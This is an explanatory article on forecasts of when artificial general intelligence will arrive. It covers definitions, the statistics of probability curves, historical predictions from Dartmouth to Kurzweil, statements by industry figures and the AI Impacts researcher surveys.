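# Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and the singularity argument that needs no date

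## What is being forecast and how a forecast is stated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, rather than at a single task such as chess or translation. People have published forecasts of when it will arrive since the 1950s, and current forecasts range from next year to the next century. Part of that range reflects disagreement about the technology. Much of the rest arises because forecasters are predicting different things, or because readers reduce a range of years to a single year.

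### The target

No test for AGI is generally accepted. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, their review for the research institute RAND. The review is a useful overview of the field, though they say that language models wrote most of its prose. They mainly use a definition close to the one in the founding charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A much stricter definition requires a machine to equal or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another gives the machine a percentage score by comparing it with a well-educated adult in ten mental domains, such as memory and reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%.

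Surveys of experts usually use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which has been defined in two ways. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) defined it as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which drew answers from 2,778 AI researchers, defined it as unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. From here on, HLMI has the AI Impacts meaning.

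That survey told respondents to leave out tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. It also told them to assume that human science continues without major disruption, so every answer is a conditional forecast that applies only if that assumption holds. Some respondents were asked instead about full automation of labour, the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition hardly differs from that of HLMI, yet respondents put full automation decades later.

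Superintelligence is a higher threshold than any of these. AI Impacts described it as machine intelligence vastly better than humans at all professions, meaning either far more capable or far cheaper. Other writers define it by the intellectual feats the machine could perform, or by how fast it could advance technology.

People who expect the same progress in AI can give dates for AGI that are years apart because they define it differently. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, published a forecast in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it an even chance of existing by 2034. He then estimates how much longer it will take for AI to become obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, with a 25% chance that it takes less than one year, 50% less than four and 75% less than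 ten. Someone who accepts these numbers and Alexander's definition would say AGI will arrive in 2034. Someone who accepts the same numbers but reserves the term for AI that outdoes the geniuses would say roughly 2038, an approximation that adds the four-year midpoint to 2034.

Even a precise-looking definition of AGI has a vague boundary. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for the research group Forethought, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it from a distance and plan for it, but as the mist thickens around them they cannot say exactly when they entered it. Ord thinks we have already entered this transition. Some writers hold that present systems qualify as AGI, though he sets the bar higher. He still finds the term useful for planning when AGI is far off, but much less useful when it is near.

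### A spread of probability over years

Nobody who forecasts AGI carefully claims to know the year. A serious forecast spreads probability over the calendar, with so much on 2027, so much on 2028 and so on, and usually some left over for "never". If T is the year of arrival, the forecast is the function F(t) = P(T ≤ t), the probability that AGI has arrived by the end of year t. Few people publish the whole curve. Alexander gives three points on it: 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If "by" means "by the end of", and the count starts from the date of his post, simple arithmetic on those points gives this division of the future:

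| Period | Probability of arrival in the period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 to end of 2027 | 25% | about 16% |
| 2028 to 2034 | 25% | about 3.6% |
| 2035 to 2045 | 25% | about 2.3% |
| After 2045, or never | 25% | no average |

The median date is the year at which the curve reaches 50%, here 2034. Alexander therefore considers AGI as likely as not to arrive by then. He gives only a few per cent to each year around 2034, so "Alexander expects AGI in 2034" would misstate his forecast. The median also doesn't show how spread out a forecast is. Another forecaster could have the same median but be far more confident about the date, with 25% by 2033 and 75% by 2035.

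The headline year also leaves out the reasons for the spread. Alexander gives some probability to early dates because AI systems may speed up AI research, though he says nobody knows by how much. He gives some to later dates because computing power may run short from about 2028, or because present systems may have a defect that their other weaknesses conceal. He puts a quarter of his probability after 2045, mostly in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

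Medians also drift as time passes. Suppose 2027 ends without AGI and Alexander changes his mind about nothing else. The 25% he had placed on that period is gone, and the remaining 75% becomes his whole forecast. His new median is the date by which he had originally given AGI a 62.5% chance of arriving, which is around 2040 if he spreads the probability for 2035 to 2045 evenly. Eighteen months without AGI would therefore make his median about six years later, and a newspaper could misreport the change as a loss of faith in the technology.

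The mode, or modal year, is the single most likely year. AGI cannot arrive in the past but can arrive arbitrarily late, so most of these curves rise steeply, peak early and decline over many decades. This puts the mode before the median, sometimes well before. Alexander's three points do not determine his mode, though the table shows that his average probability per year is highest at the start.

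Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, publishes a full probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord reads the peak of that distribution, the single most likely year, as 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that AGI will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and the middle 80% of his probability runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

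Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. When the group released a new forecasting model some months later, several newspapers reported that its forecast date had been pushed back. The group replied in January 2026 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog. They said the newspapers had compared an old modal year with a new median and had mistaken output based on Lifland's assumptions for Kokotajlo's opinion. Compared like for like, the forecasts did move later, with Kokotajlo's median for AGI going from 2028 to December 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035.

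Even careful readers can compare a mode with a median without realizing it. One commenter on the AI Futures Project blog asked how the group could expect a superhuman programmer later than AGI, when AGI should be harder to build. The table showed Lifland's forecasts as 2028 for AGI and 2033 for the programmer. The answer was that 2028 was a mode and 2033 was a median.

*What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a note on the forum LessWrong, points out that the mean arrival date is undefined for anyone who assigns any probability to AGI never being developed. Averaging over only the futures in which AGI arrives gives a conditional forecast, which leaves out the forecaster's doubt that it will ever arrive. The median is still defined as long as the probability of "never" is below half.

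Ord would rather not state a forecast as a single number. He argues that most people hear "four years" as "between three and five", which badly misreads Kokotajlo's curve, and that "no idea when it will happen" comes closer. His own curve, with a median of 2038 and an 80% range from three years to a hundred, is for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. Ord rightly admits that "no idea" understates how much information such curves contain. Kokotajlo puts half his probability before about the end of 2030, while Ord, for a somewhat different target, puts about a fifth on the five years from March 2026. A government deciding what to do this decade would want to know which of them is closer to the truth, and stating a median with a range shows the difference between them.

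### Feasibility, arrival and adoption

There are three separate questions: whether a machine could do the work, whether anyone will have built one by a given year, and when it will be in wide use. People often confuse them, so a date that answers one may be mistaken for an answer to another.

In its survey, AI Impacts asks about feasibility, and the HLMI question includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." For narrower milestones, AI Impacts counts a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to, and tells respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. A task could therefore be feasible in 2030 and still not be implemented in 2040 because of cost, law or lack of interest. Full automation of labour is also defined by what machines people could build. Sarma and colleagues misread the survey's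 wording when they describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which suggests that even specialists easily confuse feasibility with adoption.

AGI could become feasible some time before it arrives, because somebody still has to build it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord includes forecasting "could" instead of "will" among fourteen common mistakes. The gap between feasibility and arrival might be short, since companies are spending heavily to close it, but a war, a treaty or a chip shortage could lengthen it, and a forecast of feasibility need not allow for any of these. Alexander's 2034 is an arrival date. He counts AGI as having arrived once it exists, even if only inside the company that made it, because he assigns the time needed for release to the next stage.

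He calls that next stage the diffusion gap, meaning the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. His comparison is the personal computer, which he estimates took about twenty years to go from invaluable in most jobs to present in most jobs. He expects a shorter gap for AI because it has spread faster so far, and because a capable AI could do much of the work of installing itself. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer gap. Adding ten years to 2034 gives the mid-2040s, a third date from the same person with the same beliefs about the technology.

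Some of Alexander's readers missed the distinction. One commenter on the Astral Codex Ten post took "25% by 2027" to mean that employment in knowledge work should be collapsing by the end of that year, and offered a bet. Others replied that what AI can do differs from what it actually does. One multiplied a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 by a 25% chance of a diffusion gap under three years, and got a one in sixteen chance of AI doing half of all knowledge jobs by 2030. That calculation treats the two chances as independent and leaves out other routes, such as AGI in 2028 followed by very quick adoption. Alexander's implied figure is therefore probably somewhat higher, but still well below one in four.

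History offers precedents for both long and short delays. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories in which productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first use of electricity, but they also cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of launch. Using a chatbot is a much smaller change than handing a job over to one, so the comparison overstates the case for a short delay. Ord adds that a brilliant machine fresh from training might resemble a brilliant graduate. He guesses that it could need from six months to twenty years, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level, a delay that adoption figures would miss.

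A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 could thus both be right. Alexander's median wait is four years for AI that outperforms geniuses and ten years for ordinary AGI to spread. In most of the futures he considers, superhuman machines therefore exist before offices have finished adopting human-level AI, and people who rely on unemployment figures to detect AGI would probably learn of it only after it had arrived.

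### The singularity, and the kinds of evidence

The singularity, or intelligence explosion, is a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of machines designs a better one. The argument for it is about what would follow AGI, so a person can accept or doubt it whether or not they have an opinion about the year AGI will arrive.

Evidence about the dates comes in different forms. Individuals give their own forecasts, often as a single year and sometimes as a full probability curve. Surveys collect answers to one question from hundreds or thousands of researchers, while standing panels return to the same forecasters as events unfold. Prediction platforms take forecasts from anyone, but the event must be one that somebody can check, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes the target easier and the dates earlier. Calculated forecasts start from something measurable, such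 as growth in computing power or the length of task that a system can finish, and add an assumption about how much of it AGI requires. Some older forecasts can now be scored because their dates have passed. Philosophical arguments address whether machines can think and whether far more intelligent ones would follow. They don't supply a year, but they can change how much probability a forecaster should leave for "never".

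## Predictions made by individuals

The earliest dated forecasts of AGI came from individuals, several of them founders of the field. They rarely gave a probability and almost never explained how they arrived at the date.

### From Dartmouth to I. J. Good

In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote the proposal for the Dartmouth summer project of 1956, the meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. They asked for ten people to spend two months on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The group would try to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The four men predicted "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems after a summer's work, but did not say when the problems would be solved.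 Even so, lists of failed AI predictions often begin with their proposal.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, still judge the proposal to have been very wrong, because every task on the list turned out far harder than the organizers assumed. That is harsh, since the proposal promised an advance and not a solution. More usefully, they ask how it would have looked in 1955. The organizers had built working machines and knew from experience what computers could do. Computers already handled mathematics that only very able people could manage, so nobody had much reason to think that parsing an English sentence would be harder. On the other hand, Rochester's IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes, and expecting intelligence from such a machine meant assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted.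 Armstrong and his colleagues conclude that the proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time.

Researchers began to give dates for human-level machines in the 1960s. Herbert Simon, who had helped to write some of the first AI programs, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years, or by 1985. Marvin Minsky's 1967 textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. His prediction is harder to judge because "substantially" and "a generation" are imprecise.

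The boldest prediction attributed to Minsky appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, or between 1973 and 1978. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him, so the article is weak evidence of what he believed.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that such a machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, which puts his median before the end of 2000. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, which is a higher threshold than AGI. People now read the paper mainly for its argument about what such a machine would do next. Nobody had built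 one by the end of the century. This counts against Good, though less heavily than the failure of Simon's forecast for 1985 counts against Simon, because Good allowed for the possibility that he was wrong.

### Ninety-five predictions

People remember failed predictions, so a few famous failures cannot show that such predictions are bad in general. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a much larger collection in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled it by searching the literature back to 1950. They found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level machines.

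Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If the predictor had named a year with 50% likelihood, he used that year. He used the midpoint of a range and the median expert's date for a collection of expert opinions. Some people had predicted only when AI below or above human level would arrive. He left their dates unchanged, reasoning that the two kinds of prediction were about equally common and should roughly cancel out. Armstrong released the files in *AI timeline prediction data* and invited others to make their own estimates. He also disclosed that one of the 95 was his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

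The rules left much to Armstrong's judgement. He mentions phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range or an end date. Simon's "within twenty years", written in 1965, gives 1985 if read as an end date, but 1975 if read as a range and dated by its midpoint.

Predictions often differed by fifty years, and seven gave dates after 2100. Yet 34 of the 95 (36%) put AI's arrival 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The usual explanation is that a researcher who says "twenty years" gets credit for working on something that will soon matter, and will probably have changed jobs or retired before the prediction can fail.

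Armstrong and Sotala rightly call the cluster weak evidence. An honest person who thinks AI is coming but cannot see how might also say twenty years. The best-known early predictions don't fit the pattern especially well either. In 1950, Turing predicted that machines would pass his conversation test 30% of the time in fifty years. Good looked 35 years ahead, and the prediction Darrach attributed to Minsky looked at most eight years ahead.

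Armstrong and Sotala found it more damning that the 15 predictions whose dates had passed showed the same pattern as the rest. But a list of failed predictions compiled in 2012 can include only those with dates before 2012, which excludes nearly all predictions that AGI was a long way off. The resemblance is a reason to worry about new predictions of twenty years, but it does not show that the unexpired predictions will also fail.

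Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, named after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. According to this supposed law, people predict that a longed-for technology will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the predictor would die for 55 predictions, and these did not cluster around that date as the law would require. Only 12 of them (22%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death in either direction, a smaller share than put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

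### Why experts might be bad at this

The 2012 paper's case against expert dates rests on psychological research as well as the database. Psychologists have found that the nature of a task largely determines how well experts do it. Experts do well when the task repeats, when they can break the problem into parts, and above all when they quickly learn whether they were right. Forecasting AGI meets almost none of these conditions. AGI has never existed, it can arrive only once, and someone who predicts it "in twenty years" gets no feedback for twenty years. The only clear advantage Armstrong and Sotala found in the task is that everyone expects errors.

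Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish grind from insight. Grind is progress that comes from applying more work and money, and people forecast it fairly well. Predicted release dates for video games, for example, are usually too optimistic but seldom absurd. Insight means a new idea, and mathematicians rarely try to predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that has been open since the nineteenth century. A person who dates AGI by the growth of computing power is treating it as grind. That may be correct, but Armstrong and Sotala complain that people who do this often don't show that no new insight is needed.

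Forecasters can improve their chances of being right by breaking the question into parts, building a model and publishing interim predictions that can be checked against events. Some of the people in the database had done so, but a surprisingly large number had not. The two authors name Good as one who relied on his feelings.

### The spreadsheet error

The most quoted finding of the 2012 paper, that 62 experts and 33 non-experts had made almost identical predictions, was a mistake. AI Impacts noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Eight columns recorded how a person had reached the prediction, and one of them, "expert authority", had 62 entries. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read it as a list of experts, and they accept that the finding rested on an error.

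The label "expert" covered experts who offered a hunch without reasons and laypeople who relied on what experts had told them. An expert who gave an argument counted as a non-expert. The roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Good all appeared in both groups. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. The 2014 paper repeats the claim.

Armstrong then made a new comparison, using an edited version of the data that sorts people by what they do:

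| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the groups do seem to differ. AGI researchers were the most optimistic, with futurists close behind, and people outside these fields were by far the most doubtful. AGI researchers may have known something the others didn't, or people who already expected AGI soon may have been the ones who chose to work on it.

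After the correction, the predictions still disagree widely, and the dates still cluster a couple of decades ahead, except among the outsiders. The correction doesn't affect the test of the Maes-Garreau law, which never used the faulty column, or the argument from lack of feedback, which concerns the task and not the data. It does remove the evidence that expertise makes no difference to the date a person gives. The database could never have shown whether expertise makes the date more accurate, because every prediction that had come due by 2012 had failed, whoever made it.

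### Grading Kurzweil

One way to make up for the lack of feedback is to check what a forecaster said about nearer events. In their 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues examined five well-known texts about AI. They classified each text by its type of claim and type of support, identified its unstated assumptions, and drew out a claim that events could contradict. Where an author had extended a historical pattern into the future, they asked whether the pattern would still have held if history had gone slightly differently.

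Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) was the easiest of the five to grade, because it contained a long list of predictions for 2009. The reviewers split the list into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them. Each volunteer received the statements in a random order and worked down the list for as long as they were willing. Everyone judged at least ten statements, and one person judged all 172. The reviewers counted a prediction as correct if it had come true by 2011, two years after Kurzweil's date.

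Of the volunteers' 531 judgements, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", and in 11% the volunteer could not classify the statement. A statement that several people rated counts several times. The usual summary is that Kurzweil was right 42% of the time. A separate group of online volunteers was harsher, rating 57% false or weakly false, but did not work from a randomized list.

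The reviewers thought 42% was impressive, because many of the predictions were specific and would not have seemed obvious in 1999. They admit that this is hard to judge in hindsight, and nobody asked other forecasters in 1999 to date the same events, so there is no score to compare it with. Kurzweil's view of his own record is easier to assess. Reviews he commissioned credited him with 102 correct predictions out of 108 in one count and 127 out of 147 in another. The 2014 authors concluded that his model of steadily improving computers deserved more trust than his judgement, since he seemed to learn little from his misses.

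The grades are also weak evidence about Kurzweil's date for human-level AI. He has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Someone can predict well which gadgets people will own in ten years and still misjudge how far those gadgets are from human-level intelligence.

### Company heads and sceptics

People who run AI companies now tend to give dates two to four years ahead, much nearer than those in the old cluster. The Indian broadcaster NDTV collected several of these predictions in 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the news site Axios after Google's developer conference that year that he expected AGI in 2029 or 2030. NDTV explains the term, in its own words rather than his, as AI that matches or surpasses people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

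Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke in February 2026 of reaching superintelligence within two years. NDTV treats this as a date for AGI, although most writers use superintelligence for something well beyond it. Gizmodo reported that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. The same article mentions leaked OpenAI documents that define AGI as a system that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. That is easy to measure but has little to do with the definition in OpenAI's charter, since a popular product might earn that much while falling far short of human ability, and a true AGI might lose money for years.

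Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expects AI to be better than humans at almost everything not much later than 2027, according to NDTV. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026 he put the industry six to twelve months away from AI that handles most software engineering from start to finish. This second claim is easier to check, with a deadline of January 2027 at the latest, but it covers only one occupation and is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

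Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said in 2024 that AGI would probably arrive the next year or within two years, "if you define AGI as smarter than the smartest human". This threshold is much higher than the one most people set, and his timeline is among the shortest. NDTV repeated the remark in 2026 and wrote in its summary that Musk expects AGI "within the next two years", but the two years he gave in 2024 end in 2026.

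The best-known sceptics also give dates. Yann LeCun, for many years chief AI scientist at Meta, said in a 2024 interview that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. He avoids the term AGI because he regards human intelligence as specialized rather than general. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI, by which he meant a system that does any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, was about a decade away. That estimate makes him a sceptic in the AI debate of the 2020s, though a ten-year wait would have put him on the optimistic side of Armstrong and Sotala's database.

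Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, ruled out AGI in 2026 and 2027 in his predictions for 2026. By his own count, sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 came true, though Kurzweil's case is a reason to want an independent count.

### "AGI 2027"

Nathan Benaich, of the investment firm Air Street Capital, ends his yearly review of AI with predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) announced the ninth edition on 8 October 2026. The edition's nine forecasts appear in *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026), and the last reads, in full, "AGI 2027."

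Under the published grading rules of the State of AI Report (2026), every prediction should contain "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". The AGI 2027 prediction has only the deadline. The other forecasts on the list are far more specific. One is that thieves will use AI to steal the complete weights of a leading company's closed model. Another is that an agent will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks after a month of working for customers, with no upgrade to its underlying model. Lee (2026), in the Korean essay *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 Prediction Be Graded?"), contrasts the prediction with forecasts from groups that write down a definition before they give a date.

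Benaich, to his credit, grades his own forecasts. Of 69 made from 2018 to 2025, he and his colleagues count 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Vague wording has already made grading difficult. In 2025 they predicted that AI agents would make a "meaningful scientific discovery" from start to finish. Several groups then reported discoveries, but people disagreed about how significant these were, and they graded the forecast partly right. The entire "AGI 2027" prediction is open to the same dispute.

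Marcus has said that there will be no AGI in 2027, which contradicts Benaich's prediction. Suppose that in December 2027 the best system does most office work well but still makes mistakes that no competent clerk would make. Each could claim to have been right, Benaich because of the work and Marcus because of the mistakes. Defining AGI at that point would not help much, because whoever wrote the definition would know which side it favoured.

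### Interests and inside knowledge

A forecaster's financial interest in a date may be a reason to discount it. Gizmodo's article describes an industry that has earmarked trillions of dollars for data centres on the promise of AGI, and such sums are easier to raise for something due in 2029 than for something due in 2050. Benaich also has a stake, since Benaich (2026) says in *State of AI Report 2026* that he has invested in AI companies since 2013. In fairness, he did not include "AGI 2027" among the three forecasts he chose to highlight.

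One argument for taking company heads' forecasts seriously is that they see results before anyone else does. Benaich cites Anthropic's internal index, by which Claude led 26% of the company's measured model research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Someone who watched that figure rise each month had a reason to predict an earlier date that outsiders lacked. But Anthropic devised the index, and its researchers still set the tasks and supervised the work. Benaich adds that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement.

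AI developers can learn from an unreleased model what customers will have in a few months, but much less about what might hold up progress in 2029. This inside knowledge therefore gives fair support to a claim like Amodei's about software engineering within the year, but not much to Hassabis's date.

Money doesn't explain short dates very well either. Amodei has called for the industry to slow its gains in capability, which someone predicting short dates to sell AI would be unlikely to do. Daniel Kokotajlo no longer works for OpenAI, and his median of 2030 is about the same as Hassabis's date. Simon, and Minsky as quoted by Darrach, made predictions at least as bold before trillions of dollars were at stake. The doubters have interests too. LeCun has left Meta to start a company built on a rival approach, and Marcus has years of published scepticism to defend.

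Self-selection probably matters more than salesmanship. People who believe AGI is close are the ones who start companies to build it, just as AGI researchers in the older data gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. Founders can be sincere and still be unrepresentative. Armstrong and colleagues also found weak evidence, from a single 1973 source, that experts who volunteer a date in public hold different opinions from most of their field.

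Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining that a prediction came from somebody else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, so that the speaker's fame or interests don't sway the reader. Hassabis's prediction of "AGI in 2029 or 2030" would persuade nobody if it came from the Archbishop. Hassabis knows far more about AI, which gives his prediction some weight. But unless he publishes his reasons, a reader has only his reputation to go on, and experts get almost no practice at making such predictions correctly.

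## Surveys of AI researchers

A survey removes some of the self-selection that distorts individual predictions. The organizers choose a group, such as everyone who published at a particular conference, and ask everyone in it the same question, so they hear from people who would never have announced a date. AI Impacts knew of twelve surveys about the timing of human-level AI by January 2015, and researchers have run many more since. Most questioned a small or oddly chosen group, and few defined the milestone in the same way.

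### Surveys from 1972 to 2019

Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Turing and Good, conducted the first survey in 1972. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human. Their answers split fairly evenly among about twenty years, about fifty years and more than fifty years.

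Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. The median estimates were a 10% chance that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The researchers also asked respondents to imagine that AGI research suddenly received billions of dollars. This moved their estimates by only a few years, so they apparently did not think money was the main obstacle.

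Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited AI authors. Of the 549 people they approached, 170 (31%) replied. Their version of HLMI only has to match a typical human in most professions. The four groups' medians for a 50% chance of HLMI fell between 2040 and 2050, and the combined median for a 90% chance was 2075. The AGI conference attendees had a response rate of 65%, compared with 29% for the most-cited authors and 10% for the Greek association, so 72 of the 170 replies came from people interested enough in AGI to attend a conference about it.

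Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years, and 99% of them within 50. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% doubled the forecast time, so a date can depend heavily on whether the forecast is for most tasks or nearly all of them. Attendees of the conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates than attendees of the two general conferences.

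In a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do almost every task people are paid to do. Zhang's team also resurveyed some people who had answered AI Impacts' first survey in 2016. That group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. According to the page *2022 expert survey on progress in ai*, Zhang's team reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI, so much of their data is not directly comparable with the AI Impacts results.

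| Survey | Who answered | Milestone | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Intelligence of an adult human | Median answer about 50 years, or 2022 |
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | Passing a Turing test | 50% by 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups (31% response) | Most professions, at the level of a typical human | 50% by 2040 to 2050 |
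| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | Attendees of three AI conferences | 99% of paid tasks | 50% by about 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 machine-learning researchers (about 17% response) | Almost every paid task | 50% by 2060 |

The dates in the last column may get later because researchers grew more pessimistic between 2009 and 2019. But the milestones also became harder and the later samples contained fewer AGI enthusiasts, and either change could account for the later dates.

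### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts has asked nearly identical questions in four rounds, which makes its series the best record of how researchers' opinions have changed. In 2016 and 2022, Katja Grace, who leads the project, and her collaborators contacted researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 they added four more venues and contacted about 20,000 people.

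| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for the first three rounds come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). AI Impacts originally reported the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059. Small changes to the code and better data cleaning moved it to 2060, according to the paper's preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

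AI Impacts held the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the team emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. They received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. AI Impacts' announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although it also lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

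Portfolio writes that over eight years the expected wait for HLMI shrank from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop come from the passage of time, and the other 19 reflect a change of opinion. Most of that change happened between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that period. Adding four venues to the survey doesn't explain the change, since respondents from the new and original venues held similar opinions.

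The expected waits for HLMI and full automation shrank by about the same proportion between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier and the date for HLMI only 13. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for full automation from 142 to 93, a cut of about 35% in each case. Respondents in 2023 apparently expected everything to take about two-thirds as long as respondents had expected the year before.

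Their forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 identical tasks in both years, such as folding laundry and writing a good high-school history essay. The average 50% date moved only one year earlier, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later. Respondents in 2023 put HLMI 14 years earlier than the 2016 respondents had, yet they gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in both rounds. Some of these later dates were unavoidable, because anyone who thinks machines still can't do a task that people in 2016 expected by 2022 must give it a later date. Even so, researchers evidently did not calculate their new date for HLMI from the tasks that remain. ChatGPT seems to have changed their general impression of how fast the field was moving, and such an impression is weaker evidence than a calculation would be.

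### How three answers become a forecast

Each respondent gives three pairs of a probability and a number of years, and analysts turn thousands of these pairs into one curve. The result, 2047, comes from that curve, so it can be a year that no respondent named. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) separates the work into two steps, both of which require judgement: fitting a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves.

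Suppose someone gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 3 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 66. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a family of curves that statisticians often use for waiting times. Such a curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers determine it, a shape k and a scale θ, and the probability of arrival within t years is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

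where Γ(k) is the constant that makes the curve level off at exactly 100%. When k equals 1, the formula reduces to F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ), which describes an event with the same chance of happening in every year that begins without it. With θ at about 29 years, that simple curve passes almost exactly through this person's three answers.

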